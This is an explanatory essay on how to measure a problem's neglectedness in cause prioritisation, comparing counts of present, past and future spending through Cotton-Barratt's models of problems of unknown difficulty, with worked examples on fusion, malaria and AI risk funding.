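# Counting future spending when judging how neglected a problem is

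## Neglectedness and the question of which resources to count

In cause prioritisation, the study of which problems most deserve more money or work, a problem is neglected when few resources go to it. Donors and researchers who use this idea tend to favour neglected problems, because an extra dollar usually achieves more where little has been spent. The idea is easy to apply while spending stays level but becomes ambiguous when a field is growing fast.

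Suppose a field spends $30 million this year and its funders expect it to spend $3 billion a year two decades from now, which implies growth of about 26 percent a year. If the field has always grown at that rate, it has spent roughly $130 million so far and will have spent about $13 billion by the end of the twenty years. A donor who counts only the money spent so far will see a small, neglected field with room for more. Counting the full $13 billion makes the same field look crowded, and may lead a donor to value an extra million dollars at a hundredth as much.

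The discussion of this problem began in Oxford in 2014 and 2015, mostly in writing about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work on such risks are worth doing early and which late. Owen Cotton-Barratt, his colleague at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke on the returns to research at a conference in Oxford that July and developed the ideas in a series of essays. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) took up Ord's question for risks whose timing is unknown, with artificial intelligence as the main example.

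### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Neglectedness is one of three factors in a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created for comparing problems. A quantified version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on their careers. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many resources already go to the problem, since these determine how large a proportional increase one extra dollar represents. Multiplied together, the factors give the good done per extra dollar:

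good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The last term, expressed as a percentage, is 100 divided by the resources counted. Suppose solving each percent of the problem does 10 units of good, and a 10 percent increase in resources would solve 1 percent of it. If the resources counted are $130 million, an extra $1 million is a 0.77 percent increase, which solves 0.077 percent of the problem and does 0.77 units of good. If they are $13 billion, the same $1 million does 0.0077 units.

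*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that this product is an identity, because the intermediate terms cancel whatever the relation between spending and results. Any count of resources is therefore acceptable, so long as tractability refers to the same count. 80,000 Hours makes this point about indirect effort. Much biomedical research contributes to the fight against ageing without aiming at it, and an analyst may leave that research out of the neglectedness figure if the solvability figure allows for it. Future effort could be treated the same way. In practice, though, analysts can look up the money but mostly have to estimate tractability by judgement. Someone who replaces $130 million with $13 billion and keeps the same tractability guess changes the answer a hundredfold. Analysts need a theory of how returns fall as resources accumulate to know which count matches their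 guess.

### Why crowding matters

People who work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money buys less. In a 2016 talk called *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt compared this to a goldfield where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels and the last need heavy machinery. He remarked that the first book on superintelligence was a pretty big deal compared to the 101st. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which remains an extremely effective way to improve health. Governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there.

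These diminishing returns are the main reason to look at neglectedness. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, an account of practice at Open Philanthropy, Oehlsen (2024) treats all three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness in areas where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. Neglectedness can mislead as a proxy because others may have stayed away from a problem for good reasons. 80,000 Hours therefore trusts it only when the reasons for neglect are bad, for instance that most people place little value on those who would benefit. Work in an unexplored field has the further benefit of showing whether the problem is easier than it looked.

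The word "neglectedness" causes some confusion. Coefficient Giving now describes it as "whether the cause receives adequate attention and resources", which includes a judgement about how much the cause should receive. Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" for this reason. Only the narrower sense, a count of resources, belongs in the formula.

### A prior for problems of unknown difficulty

Returns could diminish quickly or slowly, and Cotton-Barratt's essays derive the shape they assume from our ignorance of how difficult problems are. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) considers one-off problems such as building an economically efficient fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old unproved claim about prime numbers. It assumes that each problem is solved once D resources have gone into it, and that anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D for such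 problems, even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of whether a problem's difficulty is this uncertain, Cotton-Barratt proposed that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent probability.

A simple way to represent this state of mind is to spread belief evenly over the powers of ten. Let z be the effort to date, which has not produced a solution, and y an upper limit on the effort the problem could need. The log-uniform difficulty prior assigns the same probability to every tenfold range between them. For the field with $130 million behind it and an upper limit of $1.3 trillion, there are four such ranges, each with a one-in-four chance of containing D. Covering the first costs a little over $1 billion, the second nearly $12 billion and the third nearly $120 billion. Each range offers the same chance of success at ten times the price of the one before, so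 the chance rises with the logarithm of cumulative effort. If Z is the total at some later date, then, seen from today:

chance of success by Z = ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z), so one more unit at Z adds about 1 / (Z ln(y/z))

At today's total, an extra million dollars buys about a 1 in 1,200 chance, and at a total of $13 billion, about 1 in 120,000. Raising the upper limit, y, from $1.3 trillion to $13 trillion lowers both figures by only a fifth, because y enters through a logarithm. A hundredfold error in Z changes the answer a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, connected his model to the three-factor framework, which he had not set out to reproduce. The benefit of a solution corresponds to scale, one over the resources corresponds to neglectedness, and the rest, including the logarithm and the probability that a solution exists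 at all, is tractability. He argued that if a problem is soluble and might be easy, the logarithm can hardly shift the result by more than about an order of magnitude.

The prior suits problems people know very little about, and outside information can overturn it. For example, a project with a predictable, repetitive part that requires 1,000 units cannot succeed on 500. If a slow but certain method exists, the probability is concentrated around the amount that method needs. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve that follows from assuming no knowledge of the scale of the difficulty. Under that distribution, the chance that one more unit brings success is a constant divided by z, so it depends on past effort in the same way.

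Some evidence on whole fields points the same way. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though there may be other causes. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. It is unclear how well such a head count tracks progress. If results did follow a square-root law in young fields, a hundredfold rise in effort would cut the value of the next dollar tenfold rather than a hundredfold, and the 1/Z rule would exaggerate the effect of crowding in the fields with the most growth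 ahead of them.

### Annual spending and cumulative effort

Z is cumulative effort, a total in dollars or researcher-years, but discussions of neglectedness are often about annual spending, R, which is a rate. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, the entry *Neglectedness* refers to resources "currently allocated" to a problem. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness mainly by direct annual spending. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* instead defines neglectedness as one divided by the total resources spent. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues for a total that includes future work, but concedes that the word "neglectedness" does not suggest this. It gives the example of infinite ethics, the study of moral choice when the amounts of value at stake are infinite. Even someone who expects future AI systems to solve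 that problem would find it strange to deny that it is neglected today.

The counts are closely related under steady growth. If spending has always grown continuously at rate g, the total to date is z = R/g. In the opening case, g is 0.23, which compounds to 26 percent a year, and dividing $30 million by 0.23 gives the $130 million. Two fields that grow at the same rate therefore rank in the same order on any of these counts. The order can reverse when growth rates differ, as in this comparison of two imaginary fields with identical budgets.

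| | Field growing 3% a year | Field growing 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending this year | $30 million | $30 million |
| All spending to date | $1 billion | $130 million |
| All spending by year 20 | $1.8 billion | $13 billion |

The two fields are equally neglected when measured by this year's budget. The slow field is nearly eight times as crowded as the fast one when measured by past spending, but the fast field is about seven times as crowded when measured by the twenty-year total.

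All of these counts appear in Cotton-Barratt's work. In the cost-effectiveness essay, he divides by total spending to date when a single funder pays for everything and is choosing between research now and research a year later. When there are other funders and spending is rising steadily, he divides by this year's budget. The 2015 report's total includes both past and future work. The formulas differ because an extra dollar has a different effect in each case.

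### A solution sooner, or a solution in time

Most soluble research problems will probably be solved eventually, so an extra dollar is likely to bring the solution forward and give people more time to benefit from it. If the field is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, one extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R of a year, provided that other funders do not change their plans in response. The denominator is therefore a yearly rate, but choosing which year's rate to use requires further assumptions about growth and difficulty.

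Other problems have a deadline, after which a solution no longer helps, or helps much less. The date may be known in advance, or it may depend on an event whose timing is uncertain, such as the arrival of a dangerous technology that the solution is meant to make safe. Cotton-Barratt mentions a cipher that protects a single message, where the techniques for breaking it have no later use. If the message concerns an attack next month, breaking the cipher the month after is useless. Extra effort before a deadline can raise the odds that the solution comes in time.

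Those odds depend on whether the total effort by the deadline exceeds the difficulty D. An extra dollar changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise fall just short, regardless of whether the other dollars are spent before or after it. Cotton-Barratt therefore takes the marginal chance of success to be proportional to 1/x, where x is everything people will devote to the problem by the deadline. For the field in the opening case, x is $13 billion if the deadline is twenty years off and about $165 million if it is one year off. An extra dollar today would add roughly eighty times as much to the chance of success under the one-year deadline.

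## The case for counting what is spent now

Most people who compare problems count the resources each one gets now. 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by asking "How many people, or dollars, are currently being dedicated to solving the problem?" and measures it by direct annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters.

Each figure corresponds to a score on a logarithmic scale, on which two points stand for a factor of ten and a higher score means a less crowded problem. The $30 million field from the opening example falls between these two rows:

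| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |

The field scores about 7 today. If its budget reaches $3 billion a year in two decades, it will score about 3. When the columns give different scores, the lowest applies, because the largest input makes up most of the resources. A problem with 1,000 staff and $1 billion a year therefore scores 4, even though its staff alone would give it a 6. 80,000 Hours also assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, which caps most scores at 10. Scale and solvability are also scored logarithmically, so adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying the three factors.

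### What a present count has in its favour

Analysts can check a count of current spending against budgets and staff lists. An earlier version of the framework also counted resources that help solve a problem by accident, but the organisation found this impractical and dropped it. If analysts cannot measure this year's indirect spending, they are unlikely to be able to estimate all spending over the next twenty years.

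Small differences in assumed growth also change a long forecast a lot. If the field in the opening example grows at 10 percent a year instead of 26, its twenty-year total falls from $13 billion to about $1.9 billion, and at 40 percent it rises to about $75 billion. An analyst who cannot choose between 10 and 40 percent has a denominator uncertain by a factor of about forty. An estimate of this year's budget is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

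A forecast may not be needed, since fields that grow at the same rate rank in the same order whether we count present or future spending. Present spending is also a reasonable guide to later spending where the neglect is likely to last. Neglect caused by indifference to those who would benefit probably lasts longer than neglect caused by failing to notice a danger, because people eventually notice dangers. Climate change and AI risk both attracted more money as the threat became easier to see. Counting present spending is therefore least reliable for problems neglected because people haven't yet noticed the danger.

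The argument from measurement has a limit, however, because even the lowest of the three forecasts is about fifteen times the $130 million the field has spent so far. If the value of an extra dollar depends on the eventual total, a rough forecast of that total is a better guide for a donor than an exact figure for past spending.

### Using the same resources in both factors

A stronger defence starts from the identity behind the framework, which holds however spending is counted, as long as solvability uses the same count. 80,000 Hours scores solvability by the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. A share of 10 percent scores 6, 1 percent scores 4 and 0.1 percent scores 2.

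Suppose a field spends $10 million this year and will have spent $1 billion in total by its deadline. An extra $1 million today would solve 0.01 percent of the problem, after allowing for everything that others will do later. The table shows the field's score under each way of counting spending, assuming for simplicity that returns stay constant as spending doubles.

| | Counting this year's $10 million | Counting the $1 billion total |
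|---|---|---|
| $1 million as a share of the resources counted | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem that a doubling would solve | 0.1% | 10% |
| Neglectedness score | 8 | 4 |
| Solvability score | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 |

Both methods give the same answer, but taking neglectedness from one column and solvability from the other gives a wrong one. Someone who counts $10 million, but judges solvability by imagining twice as much effort over the whole life of the field, will add 8 and 6 to get 14. That score makes an extra dollar look a hundred times as valuable as it is.

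To get the 0.1 percent in the first column, the analyst has to know that later researchers would have made most of the same discoveries anyway. The analyst therefore still has to forecast future spending, but as part of solvability instead of neglectedness. Defenders of the present count can accept this. 80,000 Hours already regards solvability as the hardest factor to score, because it "requires anticipating the future", and it makes some sense to keep all the guesswork in that factor so that the neglectedness figure can be checked.

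It is less certain that analysts make the adjustment in practice. The framework's suggestions for judging solvability concern proven interventions, cheap tests of unproven ones, theoretical reasons to expect progress, and long shots with very large payoffs. None of them concerns what others will spend later. The closest suggestion is under neglectedness, where 80,000 Hours suggests considering how likely someone else is to step in if the reader does not work on the problem. This concerns future effort, but the scoring table has no column for it.

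### From money spent to the value of the next dollar

Oesterheld (2017) objects in his blog post *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the idealised definitions behind this identity make the factors unusable as rules of thumb and probably do not describe how people apply them. This weakens the consistency defence, which relies on analysts using the exact definitions.

Oesterheld distinguishes three meanings of neglectedness. A cause is neglected in the first sense if more resources would lead to more promising interventions, and in the second if the person judging it cares about it much more than the rest of society does. The third sense is the one in 80,000 Hours' present-tense question, whose wording therefore dates to at least 2017. Only the first is close to a calculation of expected value. The other two matter as proxies for it, and he expects most people to use them because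 they are easier to measure.

To estimate the value of the next dollar from the proxy, we need a curve that relates spending to results, and Oesterheld argues that these curves differ in scale and shape. Ten million dollars may exhaust the best opportunities in one field and be barely enough to start work in another. He also thinks that many interventions have increasing returns at first, as people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale. He suggests that in most areas the first $10,000 probably goes largely to setting priorities and organising. 80,000 Hours expects increasing returns mainly within organisations, though it allows that they might occur across whole problems at very small scales.

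If Oesterheld is right about the early part of the curve, a tiny budget is weaker evidence of a good opportunity than the scoring table implies. But a forecast total would not necessarily be better evidence, because estimating the value of the next dollar from it requires the same curve.

### The caveat about future effort

80,000 Hours acknowledges that some problems might receive much more future effort than others, and says it has no general way to deal with this. It offers two partial remedies, one of which is to avoid "extremely low neglectedness scores". "Low" is probably a slip for "high", since a low score on this scale means a crowded problem. Growth makes a present count misleading for fields that look almost empty, and elsewhere 80,000 Hours is reluctant to give very high scores. If so, the remedy guards against extreme scores, much like the assumed minimum of $1 million. It would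 not affect the field in the opening example, whose score of 7 is in the middle of the range.

The other remedy is to "consider the future direction of resources rather than only resources today". This goes further because it lets the analyst replace the present count, but there is no guidance on how many years to include or how much weight to give them.

80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* (2022 or later, since it draws on a survey from that year) asks how much effort "will be invested in this problem by others". But its figures are annual amounts for the present or recent past. It gives about $10 billion a year for preventing the worst pandemics and under $100 million for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, and concludes that alignment receives about a hundred times less. A comparison based on the stated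 criterion would also need to account for how much both fields are expected to grow.

### A century of harm and a year of spending

The most direct objection to counting only present spending is that people usually measure the scale of a long-term problem over a century or more, but count the resources that go to it in a single year. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, Ord gives the risk of extinction from natural causes per century. To show how little the world does about existential risk, he points out that the body responsible for the ban on biological weapons has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

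Suppose a danger carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years, spread evenly, and the world spends a constant $10 million a year on it. Over the century, the world spends $1 billion on a 1 percent risk. In one year, it spends $10 million on a risk of about 0.01 percent, which is the same ratio. Comparing the century's risk with one year's spending makes the problem look a hundred times as neglected for its size as it is.

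The scoring rubric allows this mistake. 80,000 Hours scores the scale of health problems by the years of healthy life that a solution would save each year, which matches annual spending, but it scores extinction risks by the total reduction in risk, over no stated period. It also insists that scale and neglectedness refer to the same problem. Under the objection, they should also cover the same period.

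Suppose parents care equally about their daughter and all their later descendants. They can pay for the daughter's university education or set the money aside for a descendant several generations away, who they are certain will exist. That descendant will have parents too, so the daughter's parents can't conclude that the descendant is more neglected just because the daughter has their support and nobody is helping the descendant yet. That conclusion would follow only for needs that someone must meet before the later parents can act, such as preventing irreversible damage.

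One reply is that writers who quote small present budgets are only giving a rough idea of how little the world is doing. That may be so, but leaving out future work always makes long-term problems look more neglected than they are, so the errors do not average out. Another reply is that donors choose between broad groups of causes, such as global health and the long-term future, more often than between single problems. But they still need to judge how neglected each group is, and the groups differ in how far ahead their problems lie.

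Giving future people equal weight raises the scale of long-term problems, but it does not change how much work others will do on them. People in 2060 can still work on a danger expected in 2100, whereas nobody in the future can save a person who dies of malaria this year. Equal concern therefore does not answer the objection, though some people offer it as an answer because they see the objection as a version of the old complaint that future generations should look after themselves. A more serious reply is that money spent now may help build up a field, increasing what others spend later, as well as adding the donor's own contribution to the total.

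The consistency defence also applies here if solvability refers to doubling one year's effort. The framework refers only to doubling direct effort, without specifying for how long. In the example above, doubling the budget for a year costs $10 million, while doubling it for the whole century costs $1 billion. An analyst who assumes the century-long doubling but divides by one year's budget makes the hundredfold error again.

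One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the effect of extra money directly, as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill did in 2019. They assumed at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the century, and estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points. The words "would otherwise occur" exclude every catastrophe that later work would have prevented anyway. The net effect of spending now can be hard to estimate in one step. For an asteroid defence system, it is probably easier to judge separately how well the system would work and how likely a later generation is to build one regardless.

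Measuring risk and spending over the same period is simpler, and works reasonably well when both are constant. Even then, the early years matter somewhat more, because a catastrophe could come before the later money is spent. The method breaks down for a danger like advanced AI if the risk is very small this year but much larger over the century, or if the field's budget is growing quickly. The analyst then has to project risk and spending year by year.

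## Without a deadline, extra effort brings the solution forward

To project spending year by year, an analyst has to know what one extra dollar changes in each year. In a 2014 essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt worked this out for problems without a deadline. In his model, a donor to vaccine research gets credit only for how much sooner the vaccine arrives because of the gift.

### From an extra dollar to a speed-up

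If other funders keep to their plans, an extra dollar today keeps a field's running total one dollar ahead until it reaches D, the amount the problem needs. The field therefore reaches D earlier, by the time it would have taken to spend the last dollar. If it is spending R(n) dollars a year when the solution arrives in year n, that time is 1/R(n) of a year. An extra $1 million today brings the solution forward by 36.5 days if the field is then spending $10 million a year, and by about nine hours if it is spending $1 billion a year.

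Nobody knows in advance which year that will be, so Cotton-Barratt weights each year by its probability. Let p(n) be the chance that the solution arrives in year n, and B(n) the present value of having it a year earlier. Then:

value of an earlier solution = sum over all years n of p(n) × B(n) / R(n)

The extra dollar's second benefit is that other funders no longer need to spend the last dollar on the problem and can use it elsewhere. At an interest rate i, a dollar freed in year n is worth 1/(1+i)^n today. Cotton-Barratt multiplies this by a factor V, because other people will decide how to use the money. A donor to malaria vaccine research might set V at 0.8, expecting other funders to choose useful projects, though not quite the best ones.

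value of the freed dollar = sum over all years n of p(n) × V / (1+i)^n

The total value of the donation is the sum of the two. Cotton-Barratt makes three assumptions to get this far:

- Other funders' later spending does not depend on what the donor spends now (unresponsive funding).
- The solution arrives all at once.
- The benefit in a given year does not depend on how long people have already had the solution.

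He adds three more to get a formula simple enough for a quick estimate:

- Spending has always grown at a constant rate and will continue to do so.
- The difficulty of the problem follows the log-uniform prior, between the total spent so far, z, and an upper limit, y.
- The present value of a year's benefit, B, is the same for every year. This is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy quickly enough to offset discounting.

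Malaria departs from the assumption that the solution arrives all at once. According to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the organisation approved the first malaria vaccines in 2021, and 24 countries have since added them to their routine immunisation programmes. Malaria still killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. Extra money can also bring a partial solution forward, but each partial solution is worth only part of B.

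The 1/R(n) rule also treats money as the only input. Max Dalton, a research intern who worked with Cotton-Barratt, applied the model in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research into neglected diseases* (2014). He assumed that a 1 percent rise in funding produces only about 0.35 percent more research, since a field also needs skilled people. He had little data for this figure, but if it is right, the 36.5 days above fall to about 13.

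### Why steady growth cancels out

Under these assumptions, the growth rate has almost no effect on the value of an extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt calls this rate f; it is the g in the earlier formula z = R/g.

Under steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as annual spending. A field therefore takes as long to go from $100 million to $1 billion in total as it does to go from $1 billion to $10 billion. The log-uniform prior gives both ranges the same chance of containing the solution, so every year has the same chance too, until the total reaches y. That takes about ln(y/z)/f years. If p is the chance of success by then, the chance in any one year is:

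p(n) ≈ p f / ln(y/z)

The speed-up per dollar is 1/R(0) of a year if the solution comes immediately, and it shrinks by a factor of 1 + f with each year that passes. Over a long period, these shrinking speed-ups add up to about 1/(f R(0)). Multiplying them by the yearly chance and the yearly benefit gives:

value per dollar ≈ (p f / ln(y/z)) × B / (f R(0)) = pB / (R(0) ln(y/z))

The growth rate cancels, which leaves this year's spending in the denominator. Faster growth makes the speed-up smaller in any given future year, but it also makes the problem more likely to be solved early, when the speed-up is still large.

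The table shows the effect of an extra $1 million on each of the two imaginary $30 million fields from the opening section, assuming that a solution exists and could cost up to 10,000 times what the field has spent so far.

| | Field growing 3% a year | Field growing 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution in any one year | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Speed-up if the solution comes now | 12 days | 12 days |
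| Speed-up if it comes in year 20 | 7 days | 3 hours |
| Expected speed-up over all years | 1.3 days | 1.3 days |

These fields rank in opposite orders by past spending and by the twenty-year total, but in this model the next dollar does equal good in each, as their equal budgets suggest.

The cancellation is slightly less exact if the upper limit, y, is the same sum of money for both problems. If y is $1.3 trillion, the slow field has a narrower range left to search because it has already spent more. Its expected speed-up rises to 1.7 days, while the fast field's stays at 1.3 days.

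Cotton-Barratt explained, in a discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's repost of his earlier essay, that if a problem has probability p of being soluble, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if a solution certainly existed. Years of failure should lower p, but he thought a donor deciding today could use the current best estimate.

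Growth does affect the value of the freed dollar, which is about pVf/(i ln(y/z)). A faster-growing field tends to finish sooner, so the dollar is available for other uses sooner. Cotton-Barratt expected this term to be small when the benefit is large and possibly distant, and thought it would rarely more than double the value of a worthwhile project. For research into neglected diseases, Dalton estimated the freed dollar's value at 46 to 48 cents per dollar donated, but thought it could be as low as 3 cents or as high as 80.

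### Fusion as an illustration

Cotton-Barratt tried the formula on nuclear fusion, using rough figures from 2014. He put annual spending at $5 billion and the benefit of a solution at $1,000 billion a year, and assumed a 50 percent chance of success by the time cumulative effort had risen a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so:

0.5 × $1,000 billion / ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22 of benefit per extra dollar

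He took this as a sign that the world might be spending far too little on fusion, and that a more careful calculation with better numbers might be justified. He thought the model's simplifications would usually throw the answer off by no more than a factor of two or three. Errors in the inputs add to this. Halving the assumed benefit halves the answer, but widening the range from a hundredfold to a thousandfold, with the same chance of success, lowers it only to about $14.

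The answer is about $22 whether fusion spending grows by 3 percent a year or by 10 percent. Faster growth shortens the time people may have to wait, since cumulative effort takes about 155 years to rise a hundredfold at 3 percent and just under 50 years at 10 percent. But very late solutions add little to the total, because spending is by then so high that an extra dollar saves almost no time. About half of the $22 comes from the chance that fusion succeeds before cumulative effort doubles, which takes 23 years at 3 percent growth. About nine-tenths comes from the chance that it succeeds before cumulative effort rises tenfold.

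### When spending does not grow steadily

The same benefit can be added up in another way, which shows when the cancellation fails. An extra dollar leaves cumulative effort one dollar higher in every year until the solution arrives. In each of those years, it raises the chance that people already have the solution by p/(Z ln(y/z)), where Z is cumulative effort in that year. Adding up the years until Z reaches y gives:

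expected speed-up per dollar = (p / ln(y/z)) × sum over years of 1/Z

Cotton-Barratt's single-funder formula contains only the first year's term, so it divides by past spending. Under steady growth, the terms shrink at rate f and add up to 1/(fz). This sum equals 1/R(0) only because the field's past growth at the same rate made z equal to R(0)/f. Annual spending is therefore the right denominator only if the field keeps growing at its past rate.

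In this new example, which is not Cotton-Barratt's, a field has spent $100 million so far and now spends $10 million a year. Its problem is certain to be solved by the time total spending reaches $100 billion. If annual spending otherwise stays flat, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by 36.5 days, whenever it would have come.

Now suppose the budget jumps to $1 billion a year after year five. The field will have spent another $50 million by then, for a total of $150 million. The chance of a solution before the jump is:

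ln(150/100) / ln(100,000/100) = 0.405 / 6.91 = 5.9%

The expected speed-up combines the cases before and after the jump:

| | Chance | Speed-up from $1 million | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution before the jump | 5.9% | 36.5 days | 2.1 days |
| Solution after the jump | 94.1% | 0.365 days | 0.3 days |
| Expected speed-up | | | 2.5 days |

The extra $1 million buys about one-fifteenth of the speed-up it would with flat spending, although this year's budget is the same. Part of the gap comes from solutions in the very distant future, since flat spending would take almost 10,000 years to reach $100 billion. With the jump, the field reaches that total in about 105 years. If we count only solutions within those 105 years, flat spending gives an expected speed-up of about 13 days, which is still five times the speed-up with the jump.

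The steady-growth formula gives 5.3 days in both cases, because the current budget and the range of possible difficulty are the same. That is about a seventh of the right answer for flat spending and twice the right answer for the jump. Dividing by the later budget of $1 billion doesn't work either, since it gives 0.365 days, about a seventh of the expected speed-up with the jump.

The date of the jump matters more than its size. If the budget rose to $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the expected speed-up would fall only from 2.5 to 2.2 days. If the jump to $1 billion came after one year instead of five, the speed-up would fall to 0.9 days, and if the jump came after twenty years, the speed-up would rise to about 6 days. A donor who expects a large increase in funding should therefore put more effort into estimating its date than its size.

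Most of the 2.5 days comes from the small chance of success before the jump. A donor who is sure that nobody will solve the problem in the next five years should use the 0.365 days, a hundredth of the figure under flat spending. In his essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that people can often rule out immediate success. Even someone who has no idea how hard fusion is can be fairly sure that an extra $100 today will not solve it today. He argued that this matters much less when we consider the long-run effect of extra resources.

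This is reasonable if the period without a chance of success is short compared with the time in which cumulative effort doubles. Suppose researchers in the two $30 million fields are certain that they won't find a solution for ten years, and after that consider each further tenfold increase in cumulative effort equally likely to contain it. The expected speed-up from $1 million then falls from 1.3 days to about 1 day in the field growing at 3 percent, and to about four hours in the field growing at 26 percent. The growth rate now matters because the fast field has lost the early years in which an extra dollar would have saved the most time. For a young, fast-growing field that is clearly far from a solution, judging by this year's budget therefore overstates the value of an extra dollar, even if growth is steady.

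### What a speed-up is worth

The value of a speed-up depends on what happens during the time saved. Malaria killed almost 1,700 people a day in 2024, according to WHO figures. If the field in the jump example were looking for a way to end malaria, a speed-up of 2.5 days would save about 4,000 lives at that rate, and one of 36.5 days would save about 61,000. Even if the solution took years to reach everyone, starting sooner would bring the whole process forward by the same amount.

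Giving What We Can's *Medical Research* (2015), a review from an organisation that encourages effective giving, shows how much an estimate can depend on what would otherwise have happened. It describes a 2005 study by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of a legally binding promise to buy a large number of malaria vaccines. The study estimated the cost of averting one disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The cost was $15 if there would otherwise never have been a vaccine, $23 if the promise brought one forward by ten years, and $80 to $90 if it brought one forward by two. The economist Andrew Farlow argued that the study greatly underestimated how large the promise would have to be, so the absolute figures are doubtful.

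Dalton's results for neglected diseases show the effect of dividing by annual spending. Diarrhoeal diseases cause about 90 million DALYs a year and received about $127 million in research funding, while salmonella infections cause 4.8 million DALYs and received about $11 million. The burden per research dollar is about 1.6 times as high for diarrhoeal diseases. His estimated returns, 121 and 74 DALYs per $1,000, differ by about the same factor. The return on salmonella research is fairly close despite the much smaller burden because it receives so little money.

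These estimates are very uncertain. Dalton's rough 95 percent interval for diarrhoeal diseases runs from 12 to 1,216 DALYs per $1,000. Giving What We Can added that more funding might hardly change the date of discovery for some diseases, which would make the estimates for them much too high. Wider use of existing methods might also eradicate a disease before new research does, in which case bringing the research forward a little would achieve nothing.

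In a field that makes many discoveries, an extra dollar makes all later progress arrive sooner. Dalton's *How valuable is medical research?* describes such a calculation, also based on Cotton-Barratt's work. The time gained from an extra dollar shrinks as the field's budget grows, so at 3 percent annual growth the benefits add up to about 33 times those of the first year. The estimated cost was about $8,500 per year of life in full health, with a rough 90 percent range of $2,000 to $36,000. If the calculation had treated each discovery as one that nobody would otherwise have made, the benefits would have continued forever.

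A speed-up is worth much less if the problem does no harm until a later date. Suppose the field in the jump example is working on a danger that will do no harm for twenty years and a constant amount each year after that. Bringing the solution forward from year thirteen to year twelve prevents no harm, although it frees some money for other work. A speed-up prevents harm only if the solution would otherwise have come after year twenty, and the chance of that is about 27 percent. In those cases the solution comes about nine hours sooner, so the expected speed-up that prevents harm is less than two and a half hours, compared with 2.5 days for a problem that does the same harm every year from now on. If the harm comes all at once and nobody can undo it, a solution a few hours sooner helps only if it would otherwise have come just too late.

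## With a deadline, extra effort raises the odds of success

When a problem has a deadline, we should count all the resources people will put into it before then, because extra effort helps only by raising the odds of solving it in time.

### The total at the deadline

The log-uniform prior leads directly to this count. Let X be cumulative effort at the deadline. If other funders keep to their plans, an extra dollar today raises X by one dollar, so the earlier formula for one more unit of effort applies with X in place of Z:

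extra chance of success per dollar = 1 / (X ln(y/z))

The table applies this to the two imaginary $30 million fields, again assuming that a solution could cost up to 10,000 times what each field has spent so far.

| | Field growing 3% a year | Field growing 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total by a deadline in one year | $1.05 billion | $165 million |
| Extra chance from $1 million | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
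| Total by a deadline in twenty years | $1.8 billion | $13 billion |
| Extra chance from $1 million | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

Without a deadline, an extra million dollars bought the same expected speed-up in both fields. With a deadline one year away, it raises the odds of success about six times as much in the fast-growing field, which has little past work behind it, as in the slow one. With a deadline twenty years away, it raises them about seven times as much in the slow field. The advantage shifts from the fast-growing field to the slow one at about ten years, when their totals are equal.

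### Why the date of entry drops out

The formula includes the date of the deadline but not the date of the donation. Many people find this surprising, because the first workers in a field seem to achieve more than later ones.

In July 2014, two readers disagreed about this in the comments on Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). One wrote that if the amount of AI safety work is growing, someone who starts sooner can do a larger fraction of the total. The other replied that people who take the easy tasks first leave fewer for everyone else, which makes later contributions less effective, so the two effects should cancel.

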